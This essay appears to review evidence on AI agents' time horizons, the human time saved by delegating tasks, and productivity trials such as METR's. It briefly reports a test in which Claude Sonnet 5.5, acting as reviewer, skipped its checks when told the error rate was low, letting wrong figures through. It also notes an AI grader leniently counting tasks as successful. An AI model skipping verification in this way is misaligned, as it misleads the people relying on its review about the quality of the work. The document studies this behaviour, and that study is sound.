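Google's 12% is a share of code changes, not a success rate like OpenAI's. A one-line correction counts as much as a week's work. A person may also have steered an agent that would have succeeded without help. An attempt that the researcher threw away would lower OpenAI's success rate, but it wouldn't affect Google's percentage if it never became a code change.

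The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to figures Anthropic published. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent, so one eight-hour task counts as much as sixteen half-hour ones. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

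Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better. OpenAI measures how often an agent succeeds on tasks that somebody has already chosen to delegate, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all the research work, including work that nobody delegates. For example, if researchers delegated half of their work, measured in human hours, and Claude led about half of that, Anthropic's figure would be close to 26%. Anthropic's definition is also looser in that it allows supervision and requires Claude to do only most of the task. Of the three companies' measures, Anthropic's comes closest to an amount of human work, but it is also the one for which a model partly grades itself.

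### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The day after METR's November update, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared the companies' data with the benchmark trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He had already argued against expecting a rapid takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam found that the 80% time horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's in-use horizon and 41 times Google's. He calculated corresponding ratios of 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

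The benchmark side of the comparison starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI uses to put models on a single scale. Different models have taken different tests, so averaging their scores would be unfair to those that took harder ones. Epoch AI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, using the values that best fit all the scores. Because the index is measured in points rather than hours, it has to be converted to a time horizon. This is done by fitting the relationship between index scores and METR time horizons for models that have both, then using it to estimate any other model's horizon from its index score.

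Naam compares the benchmark and in-use figures in two ways. The first uses the benchmark estimate for the models behind the companies' data, which gives the ratios of 33 and 41. The second uses an estimate of the leading time horizon on September 1, which is 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the in-use figure for OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies in-use figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

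The 12-minute figure agrees well with OpenAI's results. The rough curve through the two October success rates gave 16 minutes, and changing either rate by one percentage point would account for the difference. Google's 88% is consistent with a short horizon, but a share of code changes can't be converted into minutes, so it can't be used to check the 9-minute figure.

### How large is the gap?

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections that bear on the size of the gap: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks people delegate are impossible.

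The larger ratios look doubtful because they rely on time horizons inferred indirectly from the index. Each additional point on the index multiplies the time horizon, so a modest error in points can become a large error in hours. In METR's first paper, time horizons at 50% success were four to six times those at 80%. At that ratio, an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% time horizon of more than 100 hours. METR's direct measurements are much lower. More than two months after the date of Naam's estimate, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

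The smaller ratios are better supported. With a 50% time horizon of 27 hours, the 80% time horizon would be between two and a half and seven hours, depending on whether the curve is as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's or as steep as those of earlier models. That is 12 to 34 times Naam's 12 minutes. The ratio at 50% success is about 12, and it involves less guesswork because OpenAI's own success rates pass close to that level. METR's figures therefore support a gap of at least tenfold, before any correction for differences between the tasks.

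The objection about Anthropic applies mainly to the estimate for September 1. If the leading model on that date belonged to another company, comparing it with what agents did at OpenAI or Google would exaggerate the gap. Matching the models avoids this problem and lowers the ratios to about a quarter of their size, but it doesn't show whether agents at Anthropic perform better in actual use. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticises it for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of its research.

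Impossible tasks could explain more. A benchmark's designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete as written, but a researcher may well ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. If 20% of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them.

If 15% of the tasks in both bands of OpenAI's October figures were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% in-use horizon would double from 16 minutes to 33. If 30% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 78 minutes, and the 50% horizon would be 5.7 hours instead of 2.2. Impossible tasks would therefore have to be very common to account for most of the gap. They can't be that common in every kind of work, since agents succeeded on 79% of the monitoring tasks. Real jobs also include some impossible tasks. A good employee finds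 out that such a task is impossible and says so, and an agent that keeps trying hasn't replaced that employee.

The companies and METR also judge success differently. An agent in METR's suite works alone until it submits an answer, whereas a researcher at a company can interrupt an agent after two minutes because of a new idea. If OpenAI's classifier counts that as an intervention, the task isn't an unassisted success, even if the agent was doing well. Researchers can also start several agents on the same problem and keep the best result, which would count as one success and several failures. These differences make agents look worse in company use than in METR's suite, though a lenient AI judge would have the opposite effect.

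OpenAI and METR may also count human hours differently, and this could matter more than anything else on the list. OpenAI estimates how long a human would take. If that human is one of its own researchers, METR's testers would take longer on the same task, perhaps by the hour or so that unfamiliar code seemed to add to their times. Adding an hour turns a 12-minute task into a 72-minute one and lowers the ratio from 33 to between five and six. At 50% success, the same correction lowers the ratio from 12 to about 8. The one-hour figure comes from a handful of tasks, so the lower ratios only illustrate how sensitive the comparison is and are not better estimates.

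Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than the tasks benchmarks can score, even within computer science. He credits METR with understanding this and trying to improve its tests. The difference between monitoring and serving code suggests that messiness isn't the full explanation, because both are real work at the same company and agents do three times as well on one as on the other.

He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% in-use horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. In the rough calculation for March to October, the 80% horizon also barely grew, but the 50% horizon more than doubled, at close to METR's pace. Whether the gap is growing therefore depends a good deal on the success rate used. The 80% horizon depends mostly on how agents do on short tasks, where a few impossible requests or unnecessary interruptions have the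 largest effect.

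## How much human time does delegating a task save?

Somebody has to explain the task to an agent and check the result, even when the agent succeeds. If it fails, somebody also has to repair the work or start again. An employer who wants to know how much labour an agent saves has to count all of this time.

Let H be the time a person needs to do the task alone, s the time to specify it for the agent, v the time to check the result, p the chance that the agent succeeds, and r the time to repair or redo a failure. The person specifies and checks every time but repairs only the failures, so the expected human time is

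s + v + (1 − p)r

Delegating saves time when this is less than H.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a task takes a person an hour, that explaining it takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 15, and that the person redoes every failure from scratch. An agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time, so the expected human time is 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 minutes, and delegating saves 10 minutes. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time saves 28 minutes. Even a perfect agent would save only 40 minutes, because the person still has to explain the task and check the result.

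With these inputs, delegating saves time if the agent succeeds on more than a third of attempts. It can therefore save time even on tasks longer than the agent's time horizon, where the agent succeeds less than half the time. But if checking takes 30 minutes instead of 15, delegating to an agent with a 50% success rate takes the person five minutes longer, on average, than doing the task alone.

METR's review of 15 AI code submissions provides two of the inputs: an average of 78 minutes for the original work and a rough estimate of 42 minutes for repairing the agent's version. All 15 submissions needed repairs, so we use 42 minutes for (1 − p)r. METR didn't measure the time needed for instruction or checking. If we assume 5 minutes of instruction and 30 of checking, delegating takes 77 minutes of human time and saves one minute. With 15 minutes of checking, it would save 16. The agent used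 a model from early 2025, so this example is weak evidence of how much time current agents save.

In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. He suggests collecting this data from screen recordings or a coding tool's logs.

### Checking can take longer than expected

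In OpenAI's GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation using measured checking times. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, while assessing a model's version took 109. They assumed that the expert would redo the whole task unless the model's work beat the human's, which GPT-5's did 39% of the time. GPT-5 took less than five minutes per task. Including checking and redoing, the expected total is about 360 minutes, so an expert with GPT-5 would be 1.12 times as fast as one without it. Dividing the expert's working time by the model's gives a factor of 90, but this leaves out checking and redoing. GPT-4o, which beat the human's work far less often, would have slowed the expert down.

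The 1.12 times speed-up is probably too low, because work that loses to an expert's can still be usable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, varies the time spent repairing a losing result from a full redo to none, and gets a speed-up of 1.12 to 3.56 times. If an expert redid only the roughly 29% of GPT-5's losses that reviewers rated bad or catastrophic, the average task would take about 185 minutes, a little under half the original time.

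The maximum speedup depends almost entirely on how long checking takes. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast if the expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. GDPval's calculation leaves out the time to write the request, which makes delegation look better than it is. It also leaves out the reviews that people's own work often goes through, which has the opposite effect.

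### What do missed errors cost?

The formula so far assumes the person notices every failure. Suppose the person notices only nine out of ten, and each missed failure takes ten hours to fix later. The average failure then takes up 114 minutes of the person's time instead of 60. In the one-hour example, the agent with an 80% success rate now saves 17 minutes instead of 28, and using the one with a 50% success rate takes 17 minutes longer than working alone. People also make mistakes without AI, so an employer should subtract only the time spent on additional mistakes from what the agent saves.

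The time lost to a missed error is usually hard to know in advance. Lijo therefore suggests calculating the loss per error at which delegation stops saving time, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the additional errors per task. If an agent saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, delegation saves time only when an error loses less than 600 minutes.

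Lijo also works out how long a person should spend checking, assuming each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but wastes ten hours if the person misses it. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error, and about one minute when 1% do. Below about 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the person would first have to check 352 drafts of the same kind without finding an error.

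To test what happens when a checker trusts an AI too much, Lijo had another AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, Claude caught every wrong figure. When told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, the skipped checks saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. People may respond differently to a stated error rate, but the experiment shows how a large loss of time can look like a saving to anyone who measures only review time.

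The person who saves time by delegating may also not be the one harmed by the errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. It finds that small differences in how well workers spot errors can lead them to make different choices. A worker who is bad at spotting errors may sensibly stop checking, given their own incentives, and leave the employer with worse work than before AI was introduced.

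### The cost of running the agent

We can include an agent's running cost in the same calculation by converting it into minutes of a person's pay. GDPval's experts would earn $361 for 404 minutes of work, or about $54 an hour. GPT-5's cost was 474 times lower than the $361, about 76 cents a task, which would pay for less than a minute of an expert's time.

Longer projects can cost much more. Claude Fable 5's limit of $150 per project in the Remote Labor Index would pay for 2.8 hours of human work at the GDPval wage. Spending that much could be worthwhile to replace the median project's 11.5 hours of human work, but it would exceed the wages for a two-hour task.

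### When does delegation pay despite frequent failures?

Fast automatic checks can make delegating a task worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. In the METR example, cutting the assumed checking time from 30 minutes to 5 raises the saving from 1 minute to 26. This works only if the checks catch the defects that matter, and METR's reviewers found many that the maintainers' tests had missed.

An automatic check also lets a person run several attempts at once without reviewing each one. In the one-hour example, at least one of four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed 94% of the time. If a program picked out the successful one, the expected human time would fall to about 24 minutes, saving 36 minutes instead of 10.

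Real attempts at the same task aren't independent, though. GPT-5's results varied between attempts on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If we assume it had an even chance of succeeding at each of those, four attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 65%, and would raise the time saved to about 19 minutes.

Without an automatic check, a person has to review the extra attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what would happen if experts kept asking for new versions until one was acceptable, assuming the same chance of success each time. The speed-up from GPT-5 rose from 1.12 to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, experts would have worked at less than half their normal speed, because they would have spent 109 minutes on each of many poor results.

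A person can also have agents work on different tasks at the same time, which avoids waiting but doesn't shorten the checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people can't review more code just because a group of agents can produce more. In the one-hour example with an 80% success rate, each task still takes 32 minutes of human time, so one person could get through 15 tasks in an eight-hour day instead of eight, however many agents were running.

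People delegate some tasks that they would never have done themselves. An analyst might find a chart useful but not be willing to spend an hour making it. Explaining the chart to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the chart is wrong, the analyst can throw it away instead of repairing it. At a 50% success rate, each usable chart takes the analyst 40 minutes on average. That may well be worthwhile, but the chart is additional output and doesn't replace any of the hours the analyst was already working.

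### How short must a task be for 99% reliability?

Very high reliability matters mainly because it lets people stop checking. Take the one-hour task again, and suppose each missed error takes up ten hours of human time. If nobody checks the work, delegating to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time takes an average of 125 minutes of human time per task, more than twice as long as doing it by hand. At 99%, the average is 11 minutes, so delegating saves 49. In this example, skipping the check saves more time than checking once the success rate passes about 97%.

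A 50% time horizon doesn't tell us directly which tasks an agent can do that reliably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. The chance of succeeding on a task of length t is then

p = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. It would hold if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one step ruined the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

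Ord's formula converts the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported into 8.7 hours at 80% reliability and 23 minutes at 99%. METR's curve gives shorter times, which depend heavily on the curve's slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, but the slope for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 0.4.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 0.4 |
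|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 34 seconds |

All three columns start from the same time horizon, but at 99% the figure in the first column is about 40 times the figure in the last. Ord's original comparison didn't settle which curve to prefer. A constant failure rate fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but Ord hadn't yet compared the two curves with a formal statistical test.

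### Does an agent's failure rate change during a task?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that a newer analysis of METR's data led him to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on, and the rate appeared to fall for every model. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than his first formula predicts, but worse on short ones. The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve, but gives a 99% time horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve, but concludes that time horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

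A falling failure rate may also appear only because the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If an agent had a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its average success rate would be 73% at one hour, 58% at two and 45% at four. With a single constant failure rate across all tasks, a success rate of 73% at one hour would fall to 28% at four. The agent seems to become more reliable as tasks get longer only because it has already failed most of the hard ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

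Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show whether failure rates fall during a task or tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated attempts at the same task can help, because they show how much difficulty varies between tasks. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some evidence that they rise for several leading models. However, the reanalysis relies on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than the same work set as a separate one-hour task.

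Zhao then tested that assumption on two small open models, using long chains of arithmetic in which every step could be checked. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the same steps began a 48-step task. The other model showed a larger drop at greater lengths. Longer lists of numbers in the instructions seemed to be the biggest cause. These were artificial exercises, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents doing real work.

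The same experiments suggest that an employer could delegate a long job in parts. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the model's error rate fell back to about its level on a short task. But somebody would have to check each part before the model started the next.

A constant failure rate still describes some tasks well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 runs to measure how success fell as tasks got longer. A constant chance of failing at each step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. An employer whose tasks behaved like that could safely skip checks on tasks below that length, but couldn't find the length from Ord's formula or METR's curve.

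### Why can't METR just measure it?

METR's suites have too few tasks to measure 99% reliability directly. Kwa and colleagues were unwilling to give time horizons even for a 95% success rate. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% would take about 300 tasks in each range of lengths. This number makes sense because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent tasks in a row about one time in twenty. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks for the entire range.

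Adding more tasks of the same kinds wouldn't be enough, even if none were faulty. Kwa points out that a narrow set could leave out the type of task the agent fails at in actual use.

The fitted curve cannot make up for the missing data either, because results at one end shift the estimates at the other. Kwa notes that if a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, its estimated 80% time horizon can fall, even though it is no worse at the easier tasks. The 99% estimate is even further from most of the informative data.

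### Does doubling the time horizon halve the human work?

On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, doubling an agent's time horizon raises its success rate on a given task from 50% to 65%, which cuts failures by less than a third. In the original one-hour example, where the check catches every failure, the expected human time falls from 50 minutes to 41. The person still spends 20 of those 41 minutes explaining the task and checking the result.

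The agent can also take on longer tasks, and now has an even chance of completing a two-hour one. If explaining, checking and redoing the work all take twice as long, delegating saves 20 minutes instead of 10, which is still only a sixth of the task. If explaining and checking still took 20 minutes in total, delegating would save 40 minutes, or a third of the task.

These figures also leave out Kwa's point that the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Nobody has measured how repair times change as time horizons grow, but the increase wouldn't have to be large to cancel the time saved by doubling the time horizon. In the one-hour example, if the average failure took 85 minutes to find and fix instead of 60, the person would spend 50 minutes per task, the same as before the doubling.

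## Do people work faster when they are given AI?

Experiments can measure how much time AI saves without separately estimating the time people spend instructing it, checking its work and fixing mistakes. Researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare how long the work takes with and without it. The change in speed or output caused by access to AI is called uplift. METR ran the best-known such experiment in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

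### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real issues to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool, or none.

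The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours each on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens, so the researchers could check who had used AI. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

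The size of the slowdown depends on how it is calculated. Comparing average times gives 34%. The 19% figure adjusts for the AI-allowed tasks, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. Lijo reanalysed the public data and got either 19% or 24%, depending on what is averaged. The data also can't show how often AI helped, because each task was done only once, either with AI allowed or without it. AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

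### Why were the developers slower?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes. A model with that horizon and an average slope on METR's curve would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks by itself. If the developer redid every failure from scratch, delegating a two-hour task would save time on average whenever explaining it and checking the result took less than 42 minutes. Developers could also ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help. Based on the time horizon, one would therefore not expect the AI to slow them down.

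One likely reason is that a time horizon is based on how long tasks take an outsider, while these developers knew their code very well. At the ratios METR found between outsiders and maintainers of its own software, 59 minutes of an outsider's work would take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, though the gap is probably smaller for two-hour tasks. Developers in the trial also slowed down more on the issues they knew best, which fits this explanation.

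Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it on tasks where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in such surroundings.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
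- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

The researchers found evidence against six other possible causes of the slowdown. Developers working in a familiar editor slowed down too, so unfamiliar software wasn't the cause. The researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed. The models were mostly among the best available at the time.

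The evidence on the other ten was unclear. Developers may have accepted slower work because it took less effort, and some said working with AI was easier. AI may also have led them to do more than the issue required, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour when they could use it. But those who reported doing more than planned had a smaller slowdown. Developers spent only 4% of their time waiting for the AI.

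Because the study had 16 developers, these comparisons within the data can only suggest causes. The researchers also warned against applying the result to other settings, and thought that AI might considerably speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. The participants were 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, many from smaller or younger projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they consider the results unreliable.

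| Group | Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include the possibility of no change. But METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than these figures suggest, because many of the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains never entered the trial. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining to take part.

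Developers who took part could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The measured speed-up falls when developers leave tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 14 with it, a saving of 30%. If the developer leaves two of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining eight take 16 hours without AI and 13 with it, and the saving falls to 19%. If the developer leaves out all four, the measured saving is zero.

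Tossing a coin for each task can't correct this, because the developer has already chosen the list. The trial's result can be right for the tasks on the list but wrong for the developer's work as a whole.

Missing developers have a similar effect. Suppose AI would save the first developer 30% of their time and a second developer 60%. If the second developer refuses to take part, the measured average saving is 30% instead of 45%, even if the first developer holds back no tasks.

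Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a different problem because it makes the two groups of tasks unequal. Suppose each group has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't affect and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to four hours. The average is 2.2 hours with AI and 3.8 without. But if the developer abandons the 20-hour task when AI is forbidden, the average for finished tasks without AI drops to 2 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 10% longer. Adjusting for predicted difficulty, as METR did in its first trial, would remove some of this error.

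The missing tasks lower the estimate only if AI would have helped with them more than with the others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides some evidence that it would have. The estimated speed-up was 12% for tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% for all tasks. The difference is modest, and the developers in the first trial were poor judges of where AI would help. However, the data don't include the tasks people most dreaded doing by hand.

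METR thinks the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The bias could still be large compared with the measured effect. If the new developers had held back a quarter of their work, measured in hours without AI, and AI would have saved 75% of that time, their true saving would have been about 22% instead of the measured 4%.

The times were also less reliable than in the first trial. Developers often did something unrelated while an agent was running, and some found it hard to say how long the task had taken them.

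### Time saved in agent transcripts

METR also tried to measure time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of sessions that seven of its technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed a message.

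By this measure, the seven were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true uplift. The AI's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR checked them against, but most were too long. The AI also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining.

The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR suggests its trials may therefore have missed some of the gain from working with several agents in parallel. But the additional tasks people do this way may be worth less.

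Time saved on a chosen task isn't the same as a gain in output. Suppose a programmer used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The old day's work now takes five hours, so the programmer is 1.6 times as fast. If the programmer instead keeps coding for four hours, they produce what used to be 16 hours' worth of code. With the meetings, that day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 2.5 times. The 2.5 figure measures a gain in output only if the additional 12 hours' worth of code is as useful as the first four.

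Work that people do only because they have AI is often less useful than the work they would have done anyway, because people usually do the most useful work first. METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated human time for all eight. The Claude Code transcripts also leave out work that people chose to do without Claude Code, where AI may have saved them no time.

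### What do workers say?

To measure the value of people's output more directly, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. One question asked how long it would have taken them, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Across three such questions, the median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. The median reported speedup was higher, at 3 times.

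METR expected the answers about speed to be higher. It gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the researcher is 3.9 times as fast overall, even though the website may hardly matter.

The answers about value are probably too high as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to respond. In the early 2025 trial, developers' beliefs about the time saved were off by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

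The respondents thought that AI had already increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR was running the trial that found a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were mostly different people doing different work, so the gain and the slowdown could both be real, but we can't tell from the survey whether the gain was.

Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers' output more than doubled if each line is as good and as concise as before. He notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption about conciseness is doubtful, because METR's developers wrote much more code when they could use AI.

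*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote by more than the amount of work they finished. With three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers' commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%.

### Experiments with newer agents

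The best evidence from outside software comes from a trial with social scientists. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited researchers who didn't yet use coding agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their work was also no better in quality.

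Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so some of the additional projects may still lead to publications. Starting a project is also easier than finishing one, and some of the additional projects may have been less promising.

The trial probably understates the effect of using an agent, because the two groups didn't differ much in their use of AI. For data analysis, 42% of those offered Claude Code used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. For data cleaning, the figures were 34% and 25%. The 14% is the effect of being offered the tool, averaged over people who used it heavily and people who hardly used it.

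Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and an AI grader scored their work higher. More productive researchers may have adopted the agents sooner, but without the trial, the difference could easily have looked like an effect of the agents.

The same caution applies to company records. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers at Microsoft who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They estimate that these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, which could bias the estimate, but the researchers found no effect when they applied the same method to a date before the rollout.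 The 24% is on top of any gain from the older AI tools that Microsoft's engineers already had. Pull requests also vary in size, and agents may lead people to submit more small ones.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three randomised trials of an older tool that suggests code as people type. Developers with access to the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly range from about 6% to 46%.

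Gains can be larger in work that consists of many short, separate pieces. Ju and Aral (2025, *Collaborating with AI Agents*) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an AI partner made 50% more ads per worker, with better text. If every human team was a pair, one person with an AI made about three-quarters as many ads as two people did. But few jobs consist only of making ads, and the participants didn't need a client's approval.

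A natural experiment tested whether a model with a better benchmark score helps people more. A US government directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout.

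Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3, which includes zero. The developers didn't slow down without it either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

The merge rate was a poor measure of improvement, because developers were already merging over 90% of their pull requests, almost always without anybody else's approval. A better model could also have saved time or improved the code without changing these numbers. Hua suspects people mostly gave agents work that the weaker model could already do. If so, a new model's longer time horizon will add little until people start giving it harder tasks.

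### How large is the uplift?

AI probably makes most programmers faster now, although METR's trials alone can't establish this. The returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time, and selection in the second trial most likely made the improvement look smaller than it was. The Microsoft study also points to a gain. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and concluded that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple claim about every setting. They counted 187 different measures, and a typical study used only five of them.

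Estimates of the speedup depend heavily on what researchers count. An 18% cut in time makes a developer 1.22 times as fast, which is close to the Microsoft estimate of 1.24 times as many merged pull requests. The largest figures, from 3 to 13 times, come from people's own reports of speed or from tasks they had chosen to give to an agent. The social scientists started more projects but hadn't finished more papers. For completed work, the evidence therefore supports gains of tens of percent better than gains of several times, though some people who run many agents may well be exceptions.

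None of these experiments compared the best models of late 2026 with no AI at all, so today's uplift could be considerably larger. But it would have to be much larger to match the growth in time horizons, which rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27 hours for the best public models of November 2026, though on different tasks.

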